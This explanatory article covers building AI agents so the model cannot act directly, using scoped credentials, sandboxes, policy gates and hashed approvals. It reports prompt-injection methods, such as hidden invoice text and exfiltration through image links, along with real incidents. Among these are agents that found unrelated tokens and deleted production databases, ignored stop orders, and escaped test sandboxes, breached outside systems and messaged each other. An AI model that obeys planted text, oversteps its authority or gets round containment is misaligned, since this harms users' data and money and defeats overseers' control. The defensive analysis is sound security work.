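# Separating Decision from Action in AI Systems, and the Role of Output Filters

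## What it means to separate deciding from acting

Separating decision from action means building an AI system so that the part that chooses what to do cannot itself do it. The part that chooses is an AI model, a program trained on large amounts of data that takes in text, images or sensor readings and produces text or numbers. If a model produces the sentence "transfer 1,840 euros to Harlow Paper", no money moves until ordinary software or a person reads that output and sends the instruction to the bank. The model is the decision part, and whatever carries out its choices, such as banking software or a robot's motor controller, is the execution part, or executor.

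An output filter is a related safeguard for systems that mainly produce text. It checks the model's output before or while it reaches the user. Both safeguards are possible because a model's output has no effect until someone or something acts on it, so it can be inspected first.

Many current systems run a model in a loop with tools, so that the results of its actions shape its next choice. Such a system is an agent. The US standards agency defines it in two parts: NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The tools raise the stakes. As Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, puts it, the worst a purely conversational model can do is produce harmful or misleading content, while the same model with execution privileges can leak credentials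 or destroy data. (People do act on what they read, so the first half of that is a little generous to chatbots.)

### One payment, from prompt to effect

A hypothetical bookkeeping assistant at a mid-sized company reads invoices that suppliers email to a shared mailbox, answers staff questions in a chat window, such as whether the electricity bill has been paid, and pays suppliers from the company's bank account. It consists of a language model, three tools (for reading the mailbox, searching the ledger and paying a supplier) and a harness, the program that feeds the model input, reads its output and passes on its requests. At first the assistant has no safeguards, so the harness makes every payment the model requests.

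One morning an employee types: pay the Harlow Paper invoice that came in today.

The harness sends the model this message together with a description of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. This description is all the model gets about the tool. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the descriptions go into the model's input in a syntax the model was trained on. Similarly, Anthropic's *How tool use works* notes that the company's model, Claude, never receives the code behind a tool.

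The model now writes a tool call, which is structured text that requests a named operation with given arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which each call contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input. The assistant's first call is a request to read today's mail. The harness parses it, runs the mailbox query, adds the result to the conversation under the same identifier and sends the whole conversation, now including the invoice text, back to the model. The model writes a second call, to the payment tool, giving the payee, the amount of 1,840 euros and the account number printed on the invoice. No money has moved yet, because the second call is only text in the harness's memory. The money moves when the executor, which holds the bank credentials, sends the order. The bank's confirmation goes back to the model, which writes a short reply to the employee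 with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Separating deciding from acting takes very little code. When Willison (2023) explained it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the usual method was to tell the model to write something like "action:search_email(...)" whenever it needed a search, and then to scan its output for that pattern. Willison, a software developer, had written a version in a few dozen lines of Python. Vendors have since replaced the improvised pattern with typed schemas, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces each call to fit its schema. Strict mode guarantees only the form of the call, so a payment to the wrong account can still fit the schema.

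### Who controls the seam

So deciding and acting are always separate steps. This follows from what a model is, and no product design changes it, though some make the separation harder to see. For instance, OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* documents a feature in which the model writes a JavaScript program that issues the tool calls. Each function call still comes out as a separate item, and the developer's application returns the result.

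Systems differ in who controls the step between decision and action. When a company writes its own tools, it controls that step. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* lists the application's control over how and where functions run as a feature. For web search, web fetching and some code execution, Anthropic's servers run the operation, which has usually finished by the time the customer's program is notified. The customer then gets a record of what happened but cannot insert its own check beforehand.

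In some systems, the user must approve a decision before the system acts on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at first required the user's approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an "auto mode" in which a second model gives that approval at the same point. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that new sessions on most plans would start in this mode from 14 August 2026. The bookkeeping assistant currently acts without approval from either a user or a second model.

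A program can also separate deciding from acting and gain little protection from it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted agents first ran in a single container, an isolated software environment that held the harness, the access credentials and any code the model wrote. An attacker who could get the model to read its own environment could also get the credentials and use them to open new, unrestricted sessions. Deciding and executing were separate steps, but they shared a container with the credentials. Anthropic responded by keeping the credentials where the model's code could not reach them.

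Developers can also limit which arguments the model supplies. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments the program already has. For example, a refund tool should not require the model to provide an order number if the code can supply it. Similarly, a payment tool could accept only an invoice number and look up the bank account in the company's supplier records. Because the model's call would contain no account number, the model could not get it wrong and an attacker could not change it there.

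### Four sources of harm

A payment can go wrong because of the user, text that someone planted, a mistake, or a model that pursues a goal its operator did not intend.

The most familiar case is a malicious user, such as an employee who asks the assistant to pay a friend's sham company or reveal what a colleague earns. This person has legitimate access to the chat window and needs no technical skill.

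Planted instructions are peculiar to systems built on language models, and the attack is usually called prompt injection. An attacker with no access to the assistant puts text into material the assistant will read, and the model follows it as an order. In Willison's example, an email tells an assistant called Marvin to delete all of its owner's emails. When the owner asks for a summary of the latest messages, Marvin receives the deletion request in the same stream of text as the owner's request, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words carry authority. The attacker doesn't need to know the syntax of tool calls. Willison points out that injected commands in that syntax would be easy to filter out, but plain language that leads the model to write the harmful call itself is harder to catch.

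An invoice is the obvious way to get a malicious instruction to the bookkeeping assistant. White text on a white page might tell any AI system that reads it to send the payment to a different account. Fokou relays a similar case from another source, in which a single malicious sentence in a vendor's invoice caused a large company's internal assistant to forward its client database to an outside server. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), traces the same route step by step with a coding assistant. The assistant fetches a popular project, the project's description contains a line addressed "to the AI", and the assistant downloads and runs the attacker's program. Dehghantanha calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "direct" for a user's own manipulative prompts, which belong with the malicious user above.

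Invoices also show the concept's limits. A forged invoice that only gives a false account number contains false data but no instruction. Such invoices have fooled human bookkeepers too, and a model that never obeyed planted instructions could still pay one.

Even without an adversary, the assistant can make honest mistakes, such as reading 1,840 as 18,400, paying the same bill twice, or confusing two suppliers with similar names. Anthropic's log of incidents with its own coding agents includes an error similar to the last one. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it.

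The remaining source is a model that pursues something its operator did not intend. NIST lists this among the risks of agents and says it can arise in models nobody has tampered with. One form it names is specification gaming, where a model meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. For example, the assistant might mark disputed invoices as paid when told to reduce the number of overdue ones. A model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that someone trained into it on purpose, looks much the same to the operator.

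These categories overlap. Anthropic treats "overeager" behavior as a separate category. In one logged incident, an agent hit an authentication error and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. It was working on the user's task but had gone well beyond what the user had allowed. Whether to classify this as a mistake or an unintended aim is a matter of taste, and it hardly matters to someone designing a check, because the check has to stop the same act either way.

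### Three places for a check

A builder can inspect the model's input, the output a person will read, and the action the system is about to take. The table lists these against the four sources, using the bookkeeping assistant as the example.

| Source of harm | What goes in | What comes out | What gets done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Can refuse a plainly harmful request | Can withhold a harmful answer | Can block what this user has no authority to order |
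| Planted instructions | Can flag suspicious text in an invoice | Can catch data leaking through an answer or a link | Can block the payment, whatever prompted it |
| Honest mistake | Usually nothing to find | Can catch a false statement, given the facts | Can catch a wrong payee or amount, given the ledger |
| Unintended aim | Usually nothing to find | Can catch it only where the text shows it | Can block the act without knowing the motive |

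The last column has no gaps because each of these problems must lead to a tool call before any money moves. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for its coding agent, where the defense against each threat it identified is to block the action. A rule about actions can still stop a model that hides its reasons. A policy gate is a check of this kind that sits outside the model and allows each proposed action, refuses it, or refers it to a person.

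A gate can stop only actions that look wrong from the information it has. Suppose an employee with authority to approve payments is colluding with a supplier. The supplier is on file, the amount matches the invoice, and the approval is genuine. A gate would let the payment through, as would most accounts departments.

Input checks have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can catch planted text before it influences anything, but they help little when the input is harmless and the model itself is at fault. They also have to recognize an attack by its wording, and Willison doubts that AI can do this reliably, because nobody can predict every form an attack might take. Anthropic uses an input check as one of two layers. A probe scans whatever the tools return and, if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, adds a warning before the agent reads it. An attacker then has to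 get past the probe and also get a harmful action approved.

A filter on the chat window matters most where the words themselves do the harm, as with a leaked salary. Words can also carry data out of the company. Willison describes an injected request to encode private emails into the address of an image, so that displaying the image would send the data to the attacker's server. But the payment does not pass through the chat window, and the message "Done, Harlow Paper has been paid" reads the same whether the money went to Harlow Paper or to a thief.

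### The idea in computer security

Computer security faced a version of this problem half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and commissioned a study of how to do it safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) focused on malicious users who already had legitimate access, and so could not be stopped by keeping outsiders off the machine. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

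The panel set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker would start by disabling it. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must be just as trustworthy. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, or nobody can know that it works. Anderson applied these tests to the operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but not while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The operating system itself could not qualify as the mechanism either, because at 200,000 or 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyze and test completely.

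All three requirements apply to the bookkeeping assistant. If the model can also reach the bank from a command line, it can bypass a check on the payment tool, so the check is not always invoked. If the model can edit the file that contains the rules, they are not tamper-proof. A second language model that reviews the first one's actions may be useful, but it fails the size requirement because no one can test its behavior completely, so it is not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

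In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage without anyone having to foresee the cause. Complete mediation repeats Anderson's demand that every access be checked. Fail-safe defaults means listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permissions leads to a refusal that somebody complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years. Separation of privilege requires two keys, as safe-deposit boxes do, or two signatures, as some firms do for large payments.

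The closest precedent for a separated AI system is OpenSSH, software that lets people log in to remote computers. The process that handled each connection used to run with full control of the machine, so a bug in it could give an attacker that control. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split it in two. One process, with no special privileges, handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it has to send a request to a small monitor, which validates the request, carries it out and returns the result. The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request at each stage of a login and shuts down if it receives any other. It also never releases its secrets, so the unprivileged process can obtain a digital signature, for example, but not the private key that makes it.

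After the split, about 68% of the code, including libraries, ran without privileges. The change touched about 2% of OpenSSH's existing lines, added about 3,000 new ones and had no noticeable effect on speed. Provos and colleagues reviewed the serious security holes found in earlier versions and concluded that the separation would have contained each of them, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have revealed. They also gave a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the separation would make two thirds of future bugs harmless, assuming that bugs are spread evenly through the code.

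Recent writers on agents treat the language model as the unprivileged process. Dehghantanha calls it an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before execution. Fokou proposes assuming that an attacker may have taken over the model at any moment, and placing an independent validator that the model cannot alter between it and the executor. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) find the same approach across the literature under several names, including virtualization and typed interfaces.

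The comparison with OpenSSH is imperfect. Its monitor can list the valid requests in advance because every login follows nearly the same steps, whereas people want an AI agent precisely for work whose steps they cannot list. The older mechanisms also mostly check whether a program has the authority to do something. The bookkeeping assistant has the authority to pay suppliers, and an attacker can exploit it by planting an invoice. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, and Willison regards this as the most dangerous form of prompt injection. To stop the theft, the rules would have to specify which payments the assistant may make, to which accounts and at whose request, not just that it may make payments.

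## Limiting what the executing part can reach

Whoever applies the rules for allowing individual payments will sometimes get one wrong, so a builder starts by limiting how much a wrong decision can cost. If the bookkeeping assistant's bank account holds 5,000 euros and has no overdraft, it can lose at most 5,000 euros to a forged invoice, a misread decimal point or a misbehaving model. This is the old principle of least privilege, and it suits AI agents well because their next step is so hard to predict.

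### The worst each tool could do

The first step is to list every tool and the most damage each could do. This estimate should be based on what the tool's credential permits, rather than on the tool's name. A tool called "search ledger" has to log in to the ledger, and if it logs in as an administrator, the worst case is a deleted ledger, even if the tool's own code only searches. Anyone who exploits a bug in the tool, or any agent that finds its password, can do anything an administrator can.

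Suppose the developer of the bookkeeping assistant was in a hurry and gave each tool the company's ordinary login for that service.

| Tool | Worst case with the ordinary login | A narrower permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Sends email in the company's name, deletes correspondence | Read messages in the invoices folder |
| Search the ledger | Reveals salaries, changes or deletes entries | Read supplier invoices and payments, without payroll |
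| Pay a supplier | Empties the account | Pay suppliers already on file, up to 5,000 euros a day |

Each narrower permission allows a specific operation on a specific resource, such as reading one folder, whereas the ordinary login gives access to a whole service. Ideally, the mail provider, the database and the bank enforce these permissions, so that a bug in the assistant's own code cannot remove them. An attacker could still plant an invoice that makes the assistant overpay a genuine supplier, and the company would have to ask the supplier to return up to 5,000 euros. The limit on payees also depends on who can edit the supplier records, because an attacker will try to make the assistant add a supplier if it has permission to do so.

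### Credentials and backups: the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single request, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

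Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and complains that Railway offered nothing narrower, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a long-lived token with access to the whole account, the broadest kind Railway offers, and lists narrower ones for a single workspace, project or environment. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token the same way.

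These are probably two descriptions of one token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. A token for the test environment alone would probably have spared the production database. But Crane has a point as well, because the narrower tokens on Railway's list differ in which projects they reach, not in what they may do there. None of them is a token that can change domains and do nothing else. (Railway does offer finer permissions, but for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.)

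The agent could use the token only because it was in a file the agent could read. A safer design keeps long-lived secrets out of the model's text and out of any place its tools can search. The model writes a tool call with no secret in it. The executor requests a token for that one operation from a separate credential service, uses it, and lets it expire a few minutes later. Planted text cannot make the model repeat a token it never received, and a copy left in a log soon stops working.

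Railway now offers agents something close to this. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may access, and Railway issues short-lived tokens that are never stored on the user's disk. Because this route also gives the agent only a fixed set of tools, Abdelwahab concludes that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. That goes too far, because an agent with permission to delete something can still delete it at the wrong moment. Some coding agents need direct access to a working credential. For them, Willison recommends in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* using a credential for a non-production account with a strict spending limit.

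According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also held disaster-recovery copies at another site, but PocketOS still could not access them. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

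At the time, Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway has since extended that delay to deletion requests from programs. The bookkeeping company could copy the ledger every night to storage that the assistant's credentials cannot open. A backup cannot reverse a payment, so the company might also ask the bank to hold each payment until the next morning, giving somebody time to cancel it.

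### Files, processes and network traffic

Scoped permissions cover the services an executor logs in to, but not the computer it runs on, which may have other people's files, stored passwords and a command line. To protect the computer, builders use a sandbox, an environment where the operating system or network limits what a program can access. Typically, the executor runs under its own user account in a container or virtual machine, where it can access one working folder and start only the programs it needs.

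The operating system has to enforce these limits, because a rule inside one tool does not apply to the others. Willison describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A rule stopped Antigravity's file-reading tools from opening a file that held the user's access keys, so the model used its command-line tool instead, which did not apply the rule.

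The bookkeeping assistant doesn't need a command line, so its developer should leave that tool out. Its executor does have to open PDFs from strangers, and a malicious PDF can exploit a bug in the program that reads it. That program can run in its own sandbox, where it receives the invoice, returns text and has no access to anything else.

The sandbox should also block all outbound network traffic except to listed destinations. For the assistant's executor, these are the mail server, the ledger and the bank. An attacker who got code running inside the sandbox would then have few places to send stolen data.

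### The lethal trifecta

Agent designers pay special attention to stopping an agent from sending data out because of an argument in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three capabilities can read instructions planted by an attacker, collect the private data they specify, and send it to the attacker. If the builder removes any one capability, the theft fails because the attacker has no private data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

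The alternative is to let the agent keep all three and try to detect the attacks. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that promise to catch 95% of them. In web application security, that would be a failing grade because attackers will look for the other 5%.

The bookkeeping assistant has the full trifecta. It reads the ledger, it opens invoices from anyone who knows the mailbox address, and it has at least two ways to send data out. One is the chat window, if it loads images from outside addresses. The other, which is easier to miss, is the line of reference text on a payment. A dishonest supplier could plant instructions in an invoice to put confidential figures in that line, then read them on its bank statement.

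The system can't refuse untrusted content, because its whole job is handling invoices. Taking payroll out of the ledger search reduces the private data it can reach but can't eliminate it. The remaining option is to restrict how data can leave the system. The chat window can show plain text without images or links, and ordinary code can fill in the payment reference from the invoice record. Willison also finds that the way out is generally the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful, and he praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT for this reason. The mode limits outbound requests by fixed rules, not by an AI model's decision. OpenAI warns that planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode.

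It is hard to block every route by which an agent can send data out, and Willison has collected many failures. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data only to a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own, so an attacker could have the agent upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Salesforce let its agent's interface load images from a domain that had since expired, and researchers registered it. Claude's chat product let its web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. A researcher used the exception for links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that exception.

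A list of permitted domains therefore has an easily overlooked weakness. It controls which company receives the data but not which of that company's customers can read it.

The trifecta rule also covers only data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still delete the ledger or pay the wrong supplier, so it still needs the narrower permissions.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

Permissions, sandboxes and blocked connections work regardless of what the model writes. Telling the agent what not to do is much easier, and many people rely on it.

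One of them was Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 Yue asked an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation to fit what the model can take in at once. Yue explained in a post, reproduced in Willison (2026), that compaction had lost the instruction to wait. The agent started deleting. Yue told it three times from a phone to stop, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer and halted it.

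*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Yue's screenshot shows a somewhat narrower command, to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. In either case, giving the agent permission to read mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss. The mail provider enforces that limit, so compaction cannot remove it.

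Agents also break instructions that they still have. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, includes a coding agent from the company Replit that ran destructive commands on a live system during an explicit freeze on code and actions. The user, a company founder, reported that it "deleted our production database without permission". PocketOS had also written safety rules for its agent. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

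*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases. Each task consists of an instruction, a definition of success and one or more actions the user did not authorize. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but has not authorized it to post there. In one run the agent posted anyway, published sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix. The researchers deliberately left the unauthorized actions technically possible, so the study tests how well agents keep to an instruction when nothing else holds them back.

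The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Extra reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when exposed to malicious planted text (17.6%), so a builder who worries only about attackers will miss much of the problem. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it does not prove that consulting the user caused the difference.

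Zhang and colleagues read too much into their figure when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The rate in everyday use may well be lower, because the team built its tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped. The study could also have missed some violations, since it counted only the actions on each task's list. Even so, no combination had a violation rate anywhere near zero.

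*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, gives some evidence that overlooking the rules does not fully explain why agents break them. The agents had a guide explaining when they must get consent, and they read it in 76% of runs. They still broke a permission rule in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which they had not read it. Breaking the rules did not save effort either, since successful runs that broke a rule took more steps than successful runs that followed the rules (80 against 56).

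### When the boundary has a hole

Technical limits fail too, usually because somebody wrongly believes a limit is in place. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organizations. The tests measured hacking ability by having a model break into practice machines and retrieve hidden text. The models ran without the safeguards that the companies put on their products.

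OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection. It could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages and had internet access to fetch them. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called this setup "highly isolated". The models found previously unknown flaws in the package service and got out through it. In search of the test's answers, they went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The package service had in effect become part of the sandbox wall, much as Anderson's panel had warned in 1972, but OpenAI had not built it to be secure enough for that role.

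Agents that were supposed to work separately also used the service to leave each other messages, which let them share their findings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this activity, including forbidden internet access, in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know its significance, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came only on 19 July.

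The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found that, across three incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models did not need to escape, because a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. Each model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and both Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests believed this. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

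That review had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude repeatedly called the real systems a simulation in its written reasoning. In its later assessment, Anthropic concludes that this reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. When it replayed parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still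 believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That seems right for these four cases, where the models used a connection that was already open, but OpenAI had closed its direct connection and its models found another way out.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now expects hacking tests to run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. Testers must confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and have the model try to break out under close supervision. A separate monitor watches each run and can end it. Anthropic also wants prompts to tell the model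 not to access the internet. The old prompts said it had no access, which was false and gave the model a reason to treat anything it could reach as part of the exercise.

OpenAI has also introduced more isolated sandboxes. It has rearranged its networks so that a break-in at one supporting service should not by itself open a route to the internet. It now uses its own models to help test the boundaries with simulated attacks.

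The bookkeeping company can use the easiest of these measures. Before launch and after every change, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the assistant's sandbox. The test takes a minute and would have exposed a connection like the one Anthropic overlooked.

Models differ considerably in whether they exploit a sandbox weakness when they find one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The newer model's output also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

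*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine work in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model or giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%.

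Instructions do change how often a model does something it shouldn't. OpenAI found something similar when it re-created the conditions of its own incident and measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure. With ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. But lowering the rate does not make the action impossible. An agent that met such a hole in a thousand tasks and used it 3.1% of the time would use it about 31 times.

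## Checking each proposed action before it runs

With its narrower permissions, the bookkeeping assistant can no longer empty the account, but it can still pay a supplier twice or pay 4,900 euros for paper nobody ordered. The policy gate is meant to prevent such payments. It is ordinary software that compares each payment with the company's rules before the executor sends it. An article published by O'Reilly argues that checking these rules is easier than spotting planted instructions, because a transfer either exceeds a limit or it doesn't.

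The 1,840 euros for Harlow Paper can show how such a gate works.

### A request the gate can read

The gate can check a tool call because the call's parts are separate and labeled. Here the operation is "pay invoice", the target is Harlow Paper's entry in the supplier records, and the arguments are the invoice number and the amount. If the model wrote "please settle the Harlow bill" instead, then, as O'Reilly points out, only another language model could interpret the sentence, and it would have the same weaknesses as the first.

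Free command text is nearly as hard to check. There are many ways to delete the same file from a command line, such as abbreviating the folder's name, hiding it in a variable or calling a different programming language. Whoever writes a rule that searches for forbidden text has to anticipate every variation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes that the model choose actions from a finite list and that only trusted code write the resulting calls to privileged tools. Somebody has to define every action in advance, which is easy for an assistant that pays bills and much harder for a coding agent.

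### Allow, ask or deny

The gate applies fixed rules to allow an action, deny it, or refer it to a person. The bookkeeping company might have the gate deny a payment if the supplier is not on file, the ledger shows that the invoice has already been paid, or the amount differs from the purchase order that staff entered when they ordered the goods. It might have the gate refer a payment to a person if the payment is over 1,000 euros or goes to an account number that changed within the last month. The gate allows everything else.

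These rules are only as reliable as the facts they use, so the gate reads the purchase order and the ledger directly rather than relying on information from the model or the invoice. In O'Reilly's example, a procurement agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors, but needs a person's approval above $10,000. When the agent proposes a payment of $1.2 million, the gate discards the request and notifies a person, and the payment system never receives it.

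Such rules also catch unintentional mistakes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested gates on simulated airline agents. Before an agent changed a booking, the gate read the database and checked, for example, whether the ticket qualified for cancellation or the baggage was within the passenger's allowance. The gates prevented a meaningful share of the policy violations that would otherwise have raised no error.

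*Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires a gate to return the same verdict whenever it receives the same request, identity and rules, so no AI model can take part in the decision. A company can then test its rules before using them and later reconstruct why a payment went through. But fixed rules cannot settle questions of judgment, such as whether a supplier's email is a fraud. For those, O'Reilly relies instead on making actions reversible and having people review the important ones.

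Designers have to decide carefully when a system should ask, because people who get too many questions stop reading them. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a small model to choose between the three verdicts, but its grounds for asking would also work as fixed rules. They include a missing detail that matters for safety, a claim that authority was delegated, an irreversible action with a large effect, and an action on many protected items at once.

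The Harlow payment passes every rule for denial. It is over 1,000 euros, however, so the gate asks the finance manager.

### An approval for one exact payment

The gate writes out the complete payment order, including the account number from the supplier records, and shows it to the manager for approval. It should not show the model's description of the payment, because a misled model will write a misleading description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of bad requests when they saw the agent's own description and 98% when they saw the real request, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The study did not test human approvers.

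When the manager approves, the gate computes a hash of the order, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the order changes. The approval is valid only for an order with that fingerprint. European payment law has a similar rule for online payments. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that authorizes a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates it. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* notes that the rule does not specify how to identify the payee, though an account number could be used. A gate for an AI agent should always include the full account number in the hash, since that is what a thief would change.

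If an attacker edits the waiting payment order after the manager approves it, its fingerprint no longer matches and the executor refuses to send it. If the attacker instead changes Harlow Paper's account number in the supplier records, the money cannot go to the new account, because the gate put the account number in the order before asking the manager to approve it. Had the manager approved only the short request to pay the invoice, the executor would have looked up the account just before paying, found the new number and sent the money there with a valid approval.

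Harlow Paper may really have changed banks, so the payment could now go to the wrong place for a different reason. The executor therefore compares the order with the supplier records once more as it sends the payment. If they don't match, it stops and the manager has to look again.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues that any system should make this last check at the moment an action takes effect. As evidence, the paper collects 17 security flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the user's approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen left out. In the other five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that somebody had rewritten since the user approved it.

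Models are poor at noticing such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, partway through. The prompt permitted an action only while its approval and conditions still held. When not told of the change, four of the models completed the task without authority in 25 to 34 of 36 runs each. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider did not block. Timely notice nearly eliminated the problem for the three strongest models but not for the two smaller ones. A tool for checking the approval's status made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model to use it consistently.

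The approval must also work only once. Otherwise an attacker, or a confused assistant, could use Monday's approval to pay Harlow Paper every day. Issuing a token that expires after use doesn't fully prevent this, because the system can issue a second token for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers 500 dollars, never receives the confirmation, and asks again. The system issues a fresh token and a second 500 dollars goes out, even though each token was used only once.

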